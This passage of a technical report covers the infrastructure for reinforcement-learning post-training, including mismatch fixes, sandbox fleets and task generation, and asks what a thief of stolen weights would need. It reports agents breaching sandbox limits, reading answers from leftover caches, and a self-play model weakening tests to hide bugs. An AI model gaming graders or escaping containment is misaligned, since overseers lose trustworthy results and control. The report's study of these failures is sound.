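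Both teams found their own rule best, so the ranking is unsettled. The VeXact comparison is more informative because it includes an exact run as a reference. In that comparison, truncating individual tokens and also rejecting whole rollouts with a large accumulated mismatch came close to exact agreement. But *Diagnosing Training-Inference Mismatch* warns that without an exact reference, the choice of thresholds is largely ad hoc.

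### Replaying the generator's choices

Other remedies reduce the disagreement itself. The simplest is to give both programs the same tokens. But an agent's harness passes messages as text, and converting that text back into tokens can produce a different sequence from the one the model wrote. Some harnesses also reformat tool calls or drop earlier reasoning. Miles therefore stores the original tokens on a server between the agent and the generator. RadixArk warns that with the loosest setting for matching messages, the trainer may still use a history containing a tool call that the agent never made.

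Router replay does the same for experts. The generator records which experts it used for each token at each layer, and the trainer uses those experts instead of choosing again. The trainer still computes how much weight each chosen expert gets, so the router continues to learn. Ma and colleagues found that replay halved a standard measure of the difference between the two sets of probabilities, to near the level of a model without experts.

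The records are bulky. Their size is roughly

layers × experts per token × tokens × bytes per entry

With 60 layers, 8 experts per token, 32,768 tokens and 4-byte entries, the routing data takes about 63 megabytes per rollout. GLM-5 has 78 layers, and if every layer used 8 experts, a 131,072-token rollout would need about 330 megabytes, over 600 times as much as its token IDs. A thousand such rollouts in progress would need 330 gigabytes. Prime Intellect's *RL at 1T Scale*, an account of the company's open-source training library, reports hundreds of gigabytes of routing data and traffic of tens of gigabits per second. Converting the records into ordinary Python objects slowed the company's system down, so the system now passes them along without unpacking them.

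How much replay slows training depends heavily on the software. *Relax* (2026) reports that replay reduced mismatch by 38% in both verl and its own system, but made each step 32% slower in verl and only 1.9% slower in its own. Prime Intellect reports a tenfold reduction in mismatch. RadixArk left replay off in its largest documented run, reasoning that asynchronous training has many other sources of mismatch, so replay might do little.

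Replay can also make things worse. Songlin Jiang describes two bugs in vLLM's version. In one, vLLM numbered all the layers while Megatron numbered only those with experts. In the other, vLLM had copied busy experts onto several GPUs and recorded the copy's number instead of the original's. In both cases the trainer used completely wrong experts. More subtly, Cursor found that the trainer matched the generator more closely if it overrode the record whenever its own router rated a recorded expert implausible.

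### Matching the arithmetic

The trainer and the generator can also use the same number format. Prime Intellect trains in FP8 mainly to match the generator, since FP8 gives the trainer little extra speed. Another option is FP16, which has 16 bits like BF16 but uses three more of them for precision. *FP8-RL* (2026) cites Qi and colleagues, who argue that BF16 rounding is a root cause of the mismatch and that using FP16 on both sides greatly reduces it. However, FP16 would make the weight differences sent to the generators larger, because its finer rounding erases fewer small changes. Hu, Zhao and colleagues found that 2.4% of FP16 weights changed per step, four times as many as in BF16.

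Matching number formats gets harder as they use fewer bits. To speed up its generators, Cursor used NVFP4, a 4-bit format in which each block of 16 values shares a scale. The standard version adds another scale for the whole tensor, so the rounding of one token depends on which other tokens are in the batch, and later tokens can affect how earlier ones are rounded. Cursor's training diverged with this version, so the company switched to a separate scale for each token.

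In another failure, training diverged after roughly a hundred steps because Cursor's code for converting numbers to NVFP4 used the GPU's fast approximate division. Standard division fixed it. The same shortcut has caused no divergence in MXFP8, an 8-bit format that Cursor has used since its first Composer model. Cursor does not explain why the two formats differ in this way, and a weight file would not show the reason.

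Exact agreement would make most of these corrections unnecessary, but it requires slower kernels whose results never depend on the batch. RadixArk offers it only for two dense models, with 0.6 and 4 billion parameters. VeXact reached it for a 30-billion-parameter MoE model, which is still far below frontier size.

### What carries over to a stolen model

The original developer's kernels are of limited importance to a thief, whose trainer has to compute probabilities consistent with those of the thief's own generator, not the developer's. Open-source trainers and generators exist, but the thief would still have to adapt them to the stolen model.

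| Problem | Published | Still to work out for each model |
|---|---|---|
| Weight transfer | Direct transfer and compressed differences | How the trainer's names and layout for each tensor map onto the generator's |
| Token records | Servers that store the original tokens | The model's exact message format and tool-call syntax |
| Unequal probabilities | Truncation, IcePop and newer rules | Thresholds |
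| Different experts | Router replay | How each program numbers layers and experts, and whether replay is worth its cost |
| Low precision | 8-bit and 4-bit recipes | Which tensors need more precision and which shortcuts are safe |

The first two rows are ordinary engineering, and mistakes in them should show up quickly. The thresholds and precision choices take longer to settle. A team can measure the mismatch in minutes by having both programs score the same tokens, but this doesn't show how much mismatch would make a long run fail. RadixArk's median step for a 744-billion-parameter model on 64 GPUs took 263 seconds. At that pace, a failure like Cursor's at step 100 would appear after about seven hours, and one at step 1,665 after five days. A competent team could recover from a number of such failures, especially if it started in BF16 and accepted slower generation instead of copying Cursor's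 4-bit setup.

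## Sandboxes for running code and simulated software

A coding agent needs an ordinary computer to work on, in addition to the GPUs that run the model. This computer must have the right files and programs installed, and each rollout needs a fresh one. A large training run can use millions of these sandboxes, and a stolen checkpoint does not include the software that creates, monitors and deletes them.

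### One coding rollout

*Sandman* (Yan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes how Amazon runs a rollout. Each task comes with a bug report, a copy of the project's code from before the fix, some tests and an image, which is a saved file system containing the code and the programs it depends on. A scheduler finds a server with room and starts a sandbox from the image. The model, which runs elsewhere on GPUs, then makes tool calls to read files, edit code and run commands. A small program inside the sandbox carries out each call and returns the output. Such a task usually takes 30 to 50 turns, according to Gao and colleagues.

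The sandbox must keep its state between calls, so that a package the model installs or a server it starts in one call is still there in the next. Amazon's program does this by keeping one command-line session open throughout. Small bugs here can cause damage that goes unnoticed. The version Amazon used in production runs could report a failed command as successful, and Yan and colleagues could not establish how often it did.

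When the model stops, the trainer extracts the model's changes and applies them in a second sandbox started from the same image. The tests run there, so nothing else the model did in the first sandbox can affect the score. The trainer then deletes both sandboxes.

The result can still depend on how the team configures the machine. Yan and colleagues ran the known correct fixes for 500 tasks under different conditions, and 15 did not always get the same result. For 11 of these, the result changed when the sandbox had no outgoing network access. A team that moved a developer's tasks to its own servers would therefore get slightly different rewards until it found such cases.

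### Containers, microVMs and full virtual machines

A container is a group of programs that the operating system keeps apart from everything else on the server. All the containers on a server share its kernel, the core of the operating system, so a kernel flaw can expose all of them and a kernel crash stops them all. A full virtual machine runs its own kernel on simulated hardware, which separates it much better but takes more memory. Firecracker, which Amazon developed for cloud services such as Lambda, runs microVMs, a compromise in which each sandbox gets its own Linux kernel but very little simulated hardware. *Study of Firecracker MicroVM* (Jain, 2020) puts Firecracker at about 50,000 lines of code, which leaves an attacker relatively little to exploit.

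DeepSeek uses all three. Huang, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *DeepSeek Elastic Compute (DSec)*, give the most detailed public account of such a platform.

| | Container | Firecracker microVM | Full virtual machine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kernel | Shares the server's | Has its own | Has its own, with a complete operating system |
| Start-up | 1.5 to 2.5 seconds | About 0.1 seconds | Slowest |
| Highest number reported on one DeepSeek server | 3,200 | 800 | Not published |
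| DeepSeek's main uses | Software engineering, general tool use | Security tasks, computer use | Android, commercial operating systems, graphics |

The start-up times are not directly comparable. Yan and colleagues measured the container times on Kubernetes, the standard software for running containers across a cluster, and their figures include the time to find a server and connect the sandbox to the network. The microVM figure of about 125 milliseconds, from Agent Sandbox's guide *Firecracker Sandbox*, covers only the boot. Huang and colleagues, who run both types, classify microVMs as slower to start than containers.

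Getting the image onto the server usually takes longer than starting the sandbox. With images of 1.3 to 8.4 gigabytes, Yan and colleagues measured a median start time of 17.4 seconds when the server had to download the image and 4.1 seconds when it already had a copy. *Readie* (2026) reports a separate test that also took 17.4 seconds, 15 of which were spent downloading and unpacking.

The choice of sandbox matters less as rollouts get longer. *The Rollout Infrastructure Tax in Coding-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Graviet, Pešut et al., 2026) compares containers, a hosted sandbox service and cloud virtual machines. On a trivial task, the slowest option took up to 110 times as long to start as the fastest. On a realistic task, which included copying a repository and running tests, the virtual machine took only about 1.9 times as long as the hosted sandbox. Over a rollout of 150 actions, the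 fastest and slowest options differed by 19 seconds, not counting the model's own time. DeepSeek's containers typically last 17 minutes, so 19 seconds would be about 2% of a rollout of that length. The researchers work for Daytona, which sells hosted sandboxes, the type that started fastest.

The choice of sandbox often depends on compatibility and trust. Amazon stayed with containers because microVMs need either whole physical servers or virtual machines that can run other virtual machines inside them. Yan and colleagues accept that containers give no protection against malicious code in a neighbouring container. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes starting with gVisor, which puts a software layer between a container and the server's kernel, then moving some tasks to microVMs, which behave more like ordinary Linux. DeepSeek runs its containers inside virtual machines, so code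 that escapes a container still faces another barrier.

### Snapshots and forking

A snapshot saves a sandbox for later use. It must include memory as well as files to preserve running programs, such as those in a half-finished debugging session. According to *TimeTravelContainer* (2026), Docker, the most common container software, cannot clone a running container, and the commercial service E2B saves files but not memory. Several microVM systems save both, but they have to write the machine's whole memory to storage and read it back for each clone.

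Forking turns one running sandbox into several, so different attempts can continue from the same point without repeating the opening steps. *BunshinRL* (2026) reduces the overhead of forking containers. It briefly freezes the sandbox and creates clones that share the original's memory, copying only the parts that a clone changes.

DeepSeek needs snapshots mainly because it routinely interrupts training jobs to make better use of its GPUs. The program that runs each agent used to be part of the GPU job and ended with it, so DeepSeek had to reconstruct the rollout from a log of commands and their recorded results. Since DeepSeek-V4.1, that program has run on the sandbox platform and survives the interruption. While the GPUs are doing other work, the platform moves the memory of idle containers to disk and shuts down idle microVMs after saving a snapshot, then resumes them when the next request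 arrives.

### How large the fleets are

Cursor combines most of these features in Anyrun, the platform it uses for both model training and cloud agents. A global service sends each request to one of several clusters, each of which manages hundreds of thousands of pods. Every pod is a Firecracker microVM that can run a full development environment, including a browser and a graphical desktop. A cluster can schedule more than 500 pods per second, so 100,000 would take a little over three minutes. Pods use much more of a server's resources while starting than later, so Anyrun places new ones based on current processor, memory and disk use. Cursor spreads pods across four regions and many types of machine to get enough capacity.

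Anyrun can snapshot or fork both a sandbox's files and its memory. If a training job crashes, Cursor can restore a saved sandbox and pass it to the verifier instead of repeating a long rollout. Anyrun first tries to place a fork on the same server, and otherwise moves the pod's state to a server with room. All internet traffic goes through a proxy that applies detailed rules to each request and removes sensitive headers. Some tools, such as semantic search, depend on services outside the sandbox, so Cursor runs a separate copy of its product's backend for training.

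Chinese developers have published figures for their own sandbox fleets, including Kuaishou in the *KAT-Coder-V2 Technical Report* (2026) and Alibaba in the *Qwen-UI-Agent Technical Report* (2026). Two newsletters, Daily Dose of DS and Codepointer's *How Kimi K3 Engineered Its Way to the Frontier*, give the same total for Moonshot's Kimi K3.

| Developer | Reported scale | Source |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Over 380,000 at once and about 3 million a day, in one of several units | Huang and colleagues |
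| Moonshot AI | 51 million for Kimi K3, from 1.5 million images | Daily Dose of DS |
| Kuaishou | Tens of thousands at once | *KAT-Coder-V2 Technical Report* |
| Alibaba | Up to 10,000 at once, including phones, desktops and browsers | *Qwen-UI-Agent Technical Report* |
| Amazon | 3.1 million in two weeks, for 122 training runs | Yan and colleagues |

These figures mix totals and peaks, but they suggest how much the fleets differ in scale. At its normal daily rate, one DeepSeek unit would take 17 days to create as many sandboxes as Kimi K3 needed. Moonshot also changed its sandbox system as it grew. Yan and colleagues note that it used Kubernetes for its 2025 model, Kimi K2, and AgentENV, a Firecracker-based system, for Kimi K3.

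### Processors, storage and scheduling

One DeepSeek unit has nearly 160 servers, with 30,000 processor cores and about 250 terabytes of memory. At its peak, the unit runs about 13 sandboxes per core, with about 660 megabytes of memory for each sandbox. This is possible because sandboxes are mostly idle. In Amazon's sampled runs, they spent 74% to 91% of their time waiting for the model's next action. About 90% of DeepSeek's sandboxes use no more than 5% of the processor time they requested, averaged over their lifetimes.

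Packing sandboxes this tightly can slow agents down. When other work took up half of a server, a chess-playing agent needed 45% more time per step, which matters if it has a time limit for each move. DeepSeek reduced the slowdown to 17% by giving such tasks priority and keeping other work off the cores they were using.

Amazon is more cautious and reserves all the resources a sandbox requests. One type of server has enough processors for 46 standard sandboxes but only enough memory for 21. Even so, for a 35-billion-parameter model working on Python projects, Yan and colleagues estimate that sandboxes cost only 1.7% to 4.0% as much as the GPUs. A larger model would probably lower this percentage because it would use more GPU time per rollout, while full virtual machines would raise it.

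Storage is harder because every project needs its own container image. In one week, DeepSeek's sandboxes used over 130 terabytes of image data, far more than a server can hold. Within a single job, only three sandboxes used the typical image, so keeping local copies helps little. But in sampled images, the sandboxes read only 4% to 13% of the data. DeepSeek therefore keeps the images on shared storage and fetches each part when a program reads it. In a test with 8,192 containers on ten servers, the work took about 35 minutes this way, compared with over an hour when each server downloaded complete images.

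DeepSeek also stores the operating system, the project and the agent's tools as separate layers, which it combines when a sandbox starts. To update the harness, it adds one new layer instead of rebuilding every image that contains the old version. There would be many images to rebuild, because DeepSeek's containers used over 100,000 different project layers in that same week.

The scheduler has to cope with sudden bursts. A DeepSeek job can request 32,000 sandboxes at once, and requests at Amazon once reached 132 in a second, compared with an average of 1.8. Such bursts can exhaust shared services even when plenty of processors are free. When Amazon's scheduler placed 1,000 new sandboxes with up to 65 on the same server, 254 failed to get a network address on the first attempt. None failed when it placed at most three on each server. In another test, an open-source sandbox manager with default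 settings delivered only 1,124 of 10,000 requested sandboxes. It delivered all of them after Yan and colleagues added retries and limited the request rate.

A working sandbox fleet slows training only a little. Yan and colleagues traced what the trainer was waiting for over 3,734 steps. Starting the agent's sandbox accounted for at most 0.9% of the time, starting a fresh grading sandbox for 4.5% to 6.8%, and running one set of tests for 8% to 11%. Keeping grading sandboxes ready in advance cut the typical wait from 6.2 seconds to 0.12 seconds, but it reserved about 2.5 times as much processor time and did not clearly speed up training.

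Failures add much more time. They caused the long delays in the small run that Gao and colleagues timed, and in production they occurred about once every ten iterations. *LEGO-RL* (2026) likewise found that sandbox setup takes little time on average but occasionally takes very long.

### Renting sandboxes

A small team can rent sandboxes from companies such as Modal, E2B and Daytona. *InfiX-V1* (2026) used E2B's software to create over 100,000 sandboxes during training and evaluation.

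Chen and colleagues had more trouble when they trained a 235-billion-parameter Qwen3 model using Modal's service. They ran between 96 and 960 rollouts at once, each needing at least one sandbox. At 960, some sandboxes failed to start and others took an hour. Dropping back to 96 avoided the failures but made generation inefficient. They found the cause only after the run, when they and Modal traced it to their account's resource limit. The errors had not made this clear. Once Modal raised the limit, large numbers of sandboxes ran stably. Chen and colleagues also lost runs on Prime Intellect's sandboxes, which were still in beta, for ordinary reasons such as running out of credit or letting old sandboxes use up the quota.

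Amazon's team ran into limits on its own company's hosted service. By default, the service allowed 1,000 simultaneous sessions and no custom images, but a later group of runs needed up to 1,728 rollouts at once. Even after the team obtained higher limits on starting and using sessions, rollouts timed out when too many sessions closed together. *Agent Lightning v1.0* (2026) runs its agents on an ordinary Kubernetes cluster instead of a commercial service because such services can be expensive at the scale of reinforcement learning.

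### Browsers, phones and office software

Code is relatively easy to reset because most of what matters is in files, but the standard commands for restoring a repository don't reset installed packages or running programs. When Yan and colleagues tried to clean and reuse grading sandboxes, they needed a fresh one in 8 of 64,199 checks on one set of tasks and in 23.7% of checks on another, where rebuilt files often prevented reuse.

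An office program keeps its state in more places, including open windows, unsaved documents, login sessions and databases on other machines. If an agent sends an email, resetting its computer does not remove the message from the mail server, so the sandbox has to include the server. Alibaba's phone environment, which has 20 applications, copies the device together with its backend for this reason. Live websites are a bigger problem because they can change between two attempts at the same task, and GRPO would then compare rollouts that had faced different problems.

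Grading is also harder, because calendar and slide deck tasks don't come with tests as programming tasks often do. Alibaba's sandboxes check the state of the application after the task. For a calendar task, the check might confirm that the right appointment is there and that the agent hasn't deleted another one. Someone has to write a check for each type of task, and it has to accept every reasonable way of doing the task.

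These environments do not always need the most expensive machines. DeepSeek uses full virtual machines for Android and graphics, but *BunshinRL* found containers sufficient for its web and desktop tasks. Snapshots that include memory also make resetting easier, if they cover every relevant server.

### Containment

By 2026, frontier models were breaching the limits of their test environments, so sandboxes have to be designed to contain them. Huang and colleagues report such breaches by DeepSeek's agents. Agents also cause accidents. One DeepSeek agent filled tens of gigabytes of storage by running a command with endless output, and another crashed a kernel with an ordinary file search.

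DeepSeek restricts which files each agent can open and which internet services it can reach, and can change the network rules between stages of a task. It also keeps the sandboxes on a separate network from its GPU servers and allows only one route between them. Huang and colleagues warn that these controls address only part of the problem. Controls can also fail unnoticed. In one check at Amazon, all six sandboxes labeled as having no internet access could reach the internet, because the software that enforced the label was missing.

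Someone training a stolen model might care little about safety but would still need much of this, because an agent that can find the answers earns high scores without solving the tasks. Training then reinforces that behavior.

Much of the software is free. Open Source For You's *Moonshot AI, kvcache-ai Open Source AgentENV To Scale Agentic Reinforcement Learning* reports that AgentENV came out under the permissive MIT licence in July 2026, and Amazon plans to release the main parts of Sandman. A thief could buy or rent ordinary servers to run it, although a hosting company could close the account. The images are harder to replace. Kimi K3 used 1.5 million of them, and each must contain a working project before an agent can learn from it.

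## Building the library of training tasks

A project that runs in a sandbox becomes a training task once someone adds an instruction, any data the agent needs, a grader and usually a reference solution. *Envs-FORGE* (2026), a method for generating tasks, treats these parts as one unit because changing one can invalidate the others. If an engineer rewrites the instruction to ask for a different date format but doesn't update the grader, it will reject every correct answer.

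Developers get tasks by paying experts to write them, extracting them from the history of existing software, or having models generate them. Tasks from all three sources need similar checks, which are easiest to follow for coding tasks.

### Turning a code change into a task

A pull request is a proposed change to a software project. A pull request that fixed a bug already contains most of a task, because the bug report can serve as the instruction, the programmer's change as the reference solution, and the accompanying tests as the grader. *RL Environments and RL for Science* (Kourabi and Patel, 2026) describes how the pipeline behind the open dataset SWE-rebench automates the rest. The pipeline starts with 450,000 pull requests and keeps the accepted ones that describe the problem well enough and change several files, including tests. A language model reads the project and writes installation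 instructions. The pipeline then runs the tests in a container with and without the programmer's change. At least one test must fail before the change, all the failing tests must pass after it, and the change must not break anything that worked. This left 21,336 tasks, fewer than 5% of the original pull requests.

A task can pass this check and still be unfair. Its tests may require something the instruction never mentioned, so correct work earns nothing, or they may miss part of the request, so incomplete work earns full reward. The *Beam Model Technical Report* describes how Reflection, which trained the 501-billion-parameter model Beam, uses agents to look for both faults. One agent looks for reasonable solutions that the tests would reject and, where practical, writes one as proof. Another lists the requirements before seeing the hidden tests, then tries to write an incomplete solution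 that passes them.

Xiaomi looks for the same faults by examining real attempts, according to *MiMo-V2.6* (2026). A coding agent tries each task four times, and an auditing agent compares each attempt with the instruction. If the auditor's verdict differs from the test results, the task needs review. Xiaomi also runs the tests eight times to catch any whose results vary.

For each command-line task, Reflection runs two scripts five times each: the reference solution, which must always earn full reward, and a script that does nothing, which must always earn zero. A strong model then has to solve the task within a set number of attempts. Reflection acknowledges that repeated failure doesn't prove a task impossible, so this step probably discards some of the hardest good tasks.

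The sandbox must also not contain the answer. Xiaomi deleted build logs, caches and later versions of the code, blocked the network, and then told an agent to try to cheat. The agent found many ways to cheat that Xiaomi had never seen during training, and Xiaomi repeated the cleanup until the agent's attempts failed in every environment.

Much of the work of preparing mathematics and science tasks is wording the questions precisely. If the reference answer is 3.5 m/s, a grader may accept 3.51 m/s from one rollout and reject it from another. The answer may also depend on whether the model uses 9.8 or 9.81 m/s² for gravity. Reflection rewrites such questions to specify the units, precision and constants. It also drops questions whose answers are easy to guess, because they would teach the model to guess.

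### Removing a feature and asking the model to rebuild it

Mining can only find problems that programmers had and documented. Models can create more problems in the same projects by breaking working code. Cursor's *Introducing Composer 2.5* describes a method called feature deletion, in which an agent receives a working codebase with many tests and deletes code to remove a specific feature while keeping everything else working. The model being trained then has to rebuild the feature, and the tests determine its reward.

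Reflection uses nearly the same method and gives more detail about the checks. For an invented calendar program with 400 tests, 12 of them for repeating events, the whole procedure might look like this:

1. An agent deletes the code for repeating events and repairs anything that depended on it.
2. The pipeline runs all 400 tests. The 12 tests for repeating events must fail and the other 388 must pass. If only 350 pass, the agent has removed too much.
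3. The pipeline restores the deleted code and confirms that all 400 tests pass, which proves that a solution exists.
4. The agent describes the missing feature in an instruction. The pipeline prepares a sandbox without the deleted code or the 12 tests, and searches it for surviving copies of either.
5. The model in training explores the project and writes its own version of the feature.
6. The grader applies the model's changes to a fresh copy, puts the 12 tests back and runs all 400. The model earns a reward of 1 if they all pass and 0 otherwise.

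Nobody has to write or grade a solution by hand. However, the 12 original tests may depend on internal details that a new version need not share. Reflection therefore grades with hidden integration tests, which check how parts of the program work together and are meant to accept different implementations. Finding every trace of the deleted code is also difficult. Cursor caught its model reconstructing part of a deleted function from a leftover cache.

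Cursor's model began to solve most of the existing tasks during training, so the company selected and created harder ones throughout the run. It used 25 times as many synthetic tasks for Composer 2.5 as for Composer 2.

Deleting code also seems to produce better tasks than asking a model to insert a bug. *Toward Training Superintelligent Software Agents through Self-Play SWE-RL* (Wei, Sun and colleagues, 2025) compares the two methods. When a model was told only to insert bugs, it tended to change single lines, such as setting a variable to 1 instead of 0, and training on these bugs helped least. Removing large pieces of code worked better, and mixing such removals with reversals of old changes from the project's history worked best.

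### Comparing experts, repositories and models

Reflection drew on all three sources. Open-source tasks helped early on but needed heavy filtering once the model became strong. The open command-line tasks did not meet Reflection's standard. Tasks from vendors were difficult and well made, but expensive. Reflection found that its own automated pipelines could supply enough tasks of the right quality and difficulty.

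For the research group Epoch AI, Barber and Denain interviewed 18 people about this market, nine in calls and nine by text or email. The interviewees worked at startups that sell environments, at frontier labs and at newer AI labs. Several put the usual price at $200 to $2,000 per task. A complex software task could cost $20,000, but this was rare. Exclusive rights made a deal four to five times as expensive.

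Some tasks also need a copy of a commercial product. Barber and Denain cite about $20,000 for a copy of a simple website, and one interviewee mentioned around $300,000 for a good copy of something as complex as Slack. One copy can support hundreds of tasks, so a $300,000 copy used for 300 tasks would add $1,000 to the cost of each.

The interviewees consistently named resistance to cheating as the most important sign of quality, and one founder said checking for it took many rounds. Another founder said finding experts was fairly easy, but managing them and checking their work was hard. One researcher worried about contractors using language models to do their work. Another said many website copies were too buggy to be useful. People who sell environments have an interest in stressing how hard it is to make good ones, but researchers at labs raised much the same problems.

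Generated tasks can be much cheaper. *Is Your Long-Horizon Benchmark Really Deep?* (2026) describes a pipeline that used 136 existing environments to produce 105 acceptable command-line tasks for $113.66, or $1.08 each. That is less than 1% of the lowest price in the interviews, although it excludes the cost of evaluation and of building the original environments. DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash solved only 54 of the tasks, so they weren't trivial. By the paper's measure of depth, they had a median of 45 turns, compared with 5 to 9 in existing synthetic collections.

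| Source of tasks | Main strength | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Experts | Can cover professional work that leaves no public record | Price, and the difficulty of supervising many contractors |
| Code repositories | Realistic problems that come with tests | Few changes qualify, and the solution may be online |
| Models | Low price, large numbers and adjustable difficulty | Repetition, errors and leftover traces of the answer |

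### How much a task is worth

Erdil, Barnett and Besiroglu (2025), in *Cheap RL tasks will waste compute*, argue that developers should pay more for tasks. Their company, Mechanize, sells environments, so it would benefit if developers agreed. They estimate the cost of generating rollouts for one task in one training run as

500,000 tokens × $15 per million tokens × 64 rollouts = $480

If a developer uses the task in five runs, the total is $2,400. They argue that buying a $100 task would then be a false economy, because a poor task wastes the compute spent on it. In August 2025, they predicted that within about a year labs would pay a few thousand dollars per task and favour quality over quantity.

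Their inputs all raise the estimate. The $15 was the price xAI charged customers for output from its Grok 4 model, which overstates the cost to someone running their own copy. Erdil and colleagues defend it as an opportunity cost, because xAI could have sold the same computing time. That argument hardly applies to a thief, who cannot openly sell access to a stolen model. They projected the 500,000 tokens from rollouts that averaged about 100,000 at the time. They attribute the group size of 64 to DeepSeek-R1, but DeepSeek reported using 16 for R1-Zero. A group of 16 would reduce the $480 to $120.

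A post on the blog of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, gives a much lower estimate of $10 to $1,000 in compute for a hard software-engineering task, assuming 100 to 1,000 rollouts at 10 cents to $1 each. Mechanize's five runs involve 320 rollouts, which is within that range, so the estimates differ because Mechanize puts the price of a rollout at $7.50. One reader of the Redwood post thought its estimate was 10 to 100 times too low because a run might involve 100 steps with 100 rollouts each. But a run normally spreads its rollouts over many tasks, so this seems to overstate the cost per task.

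Rental prices suggest that the lower estimate is more accurate for someone who controls the weights. *Modern Post-Training* (Brown, 2026) estimates that training GLM-5 for three days on 28 machines costs about $50,000, or roughly $3 per GPU-hour if each machine has eight GPUs. In the Qwen3-235B run described earlier, 256 GPUs delivered 1.95 rollouts per second. At $3 per GPU-hour, each rollout would cost about 11 cents, including the trainer's share and the discarded attempts, and a group of 64 would cost about $7. Half-million-token rollouts from a larger model could easily cost ten times as much or more, but reaching Mechanize's figure would take almost 70 times as much.

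The predicted task prices also look too high. The interviewees' usual range mostly falls below a few thousand dollars, and Reflection, Xiaomi, DeepSeek and Cursor all expanded automated task generation in 2026. The leading closed labs publish less about their spending and may still pay that much for their best tasks. At $1 per rollout, 320 rollouts would cost $320, which could justify paying an expert for some tasks but also makes it affordable to try many generated tasks and discard the bad ones.

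### What is publicly available

By February 2026, Prime Intellect's public Environments Hub had over 1,000 environments from more than 250 creators, according to the company's *Introducing Lab* (2026). Each environment includes tasks, a harness and scoring rules. Brown describes a newer version of the software that separates the tasks from the harness, so a user can run the same tasks with different agents, such as Codex or Claude Code.

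There are also large public datasets of coding tasks. Developers' own libraries can be much larger, as *GLM-5* (2026) and the *Qwen3-Coder-Next Technical Report* (2026) show.

| Collection | Size | Type | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-Gym | 2,400 tasks from 11 projects | Public dataset | Wei and colleagues |
| R2E-Gym | Over 8,000 tasks | Public dataset | Wei and colleagues |
| SWE-rebench | Over 21,000 tasks | Public dataset | Wei and colleagues |
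| SWE-smith | 50,000 tasks from 128 repositories | Public dataset | Wei and colleagues |
| MiMo-V2.6 release | About 3,000 coding, 2,000 web-design, 1,000 security and 1,000 office tasks | Public dataset with graders | *MiMo-V2.6* |
| GLM-5 | Over 10,000 coding environments | Developer's training library | *GLM-5* |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 24,667 coding tasks | Developer's training library | Kourabi and Patel |
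| Qwen3-Coder-Next | About 800,000 coding tasks | Developer's training library | *Qwen3-Coder-Next Technical Report* |

Researchers have built collections for other kinds of work too. *EnvSched* (2026) lists three for agents that use software tools, with 85, 191 and 1,000 environments. *Work Agents* (2026), a survey, lists WorkForge, with 16,665 tasks, and WorkBorne, with 7,882 environments. The survey recommends that developers also report how many attempts they needed and what verification cost. Size alone is a poor measure of quality. In one comparison the survey cites, two models trained on the same number of examples, one in environments that offered a single service and the other in environments that combined several. The first succeeded on 12.8% of an office-automation benchmark and the second on 33.3%.

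Xiaomi used its public tasks to train a 9-billion-parameter model, which improved on all 11 evaluations. Its score on Terminal-Bench 2.1, a set of command-line tasks, rose from 37.1 to 52.8. But a small model has more to learn from such tasks than a frontier model does. Chen and colleagues' GLM-5 training run stalled because so many of its problems were too easy for the model. A thief could download tens of thousands of tasks in an afternoon, but few of them might be hard enough for the stolen model.

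### Whether a model can write its own next tasks

*DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026) reports that the model is becoming able to construct its own training tasks, though far from perfectly. DeepSeek trains it to improve by rewarding tasks that are difficult and free of serious errors. For coding, one agent chooses a starting point in a project and plans additions. Another prepares the container and the tests, and several others attempt the task. An inspector then reviews the task and the attempts, and a repair agent fixes any faults before the task is checked again. DeepSeek used standard training algorithms and attributes essentially all of the model's gains to better data and environments.

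A model that has information the solver lacks can set problems that it could not solve without that information. In feature deletion, for example, the task writer has seen the original code. *Verifiable Hidden Dynamics Play* (2026) uses a similar advantage in mathematics by building interactive tasks around problems that existing software can already solve. Training on these tasks raised a 35-billion-parameter model's average score on five families of optimization problems from 0.204 to 0.815. The model also improved on eight families it had not seen in training.

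An earlier DeepSeek experiment also suggests that models can learn general skills from generated tasks. *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025) reports that a sample of 50 such tasks was hard for both the model that wrote them and leading closed models. Reinforcement learning on generated tasks alone improved results on three separate tool-use benchmarks.

Wei and colleagues tested the idea most directly. They had one 32-billion-parameter model take turns breaking software and repairing it. After creating a bug, the model also weakened the project's tests to hide it. The solver received the original tests as its only description of the problem. If s is the share of repair attempts that succeeded, the bug writer's reward was

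1 − 1.8s if some attempts succeeded and others failed
−0.8 if all succeeded or all failed
−1 if the bug did not pass the validity checks

A bug the model repaired in one attempt out of eight earned the writer a reward of about 0.78, while one it repaired half the time earned only 0.1, so the writer did best with bugs the model rarely repaired. Yet a simpler reward that only checked whether the bug was valid worked almost as well. Wei and colleagues suspect that the success rate was too noisy for the writer to learn much from.

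This self-play raised the model's score by 10.4 points on SWE-bench Verified and 7.8 on SWE-Bench Pro, two sets of real programming problems. Throughout training, the model outscored one trained in the same containers on human-written problem descriptions and tests. Training only on saved bugs from earlier self-play worked less well, which suggests that tasks are more useful when they change along with the model. The experiment used a fairly small model and began with working containers, so it doesn't show how far a frontier model could go with this method.

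*Toward LLM Self-Play Under Data Scarcity* (2026) warns that a model left to invent its own tasks tends to repeat familiar ones. Reflection counters this by giving the model varied starting material. For university mathematics, a model designed courses in 38 areas, then wrote questions that combined concepts from them.

Choosing tasks by difficulty alone is also unreliable, because two tasks with the same success rate can train different skills. *CompassPlay* (2026) therefore checks whether training on a new task would move the weights in the same direction as training on a fixed set of reference problems with known solutions. In its coding experiments, the reference problems came from outside the self-play loop.

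Millions of software projects are public, so a thief with a strong coding model and enough computing to test tasks and discard bad ones could probably keep producing coding problems for some time. Tasks for other kinds of work would be harder to build. Xiaomi bases some tasks on its employees' everyday requests, and DeepSeek turns failures that its staff encounter into new environments. A thief who had to keep the model secret would have few users to reveal where it fails.

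## Choosing prompts of the right difficulty

GRPO gets no training signal from a group of rollouts that all earn the same reward, so a prompt is useful only while the model sometimes solves it and sometimes fails. A pool of prompts that suited one model may therefore be nearly useless for a stronger one.

### How often a prompt gives a signal

Let p be the probability that the model solves a prompt in one attempt. A group of G independent rollouts is all correct with probability p^G and all wrong with probability (1 − p)^G. If rewards are simply right or wrong, the chance of a mixed group, and therefore of a signal, is

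1 − p^G − (1 − p)^G

| Solve rate p | Chance of a mixed group, G = 16 | Chance of a mixed group, G = 128 | Reward variance, p(1 − p) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.250 |
| 0.95 | 0.56 | 1.00 | 0.048 |
| 0.99 | 0.15 | 0.72 | 0.010 |
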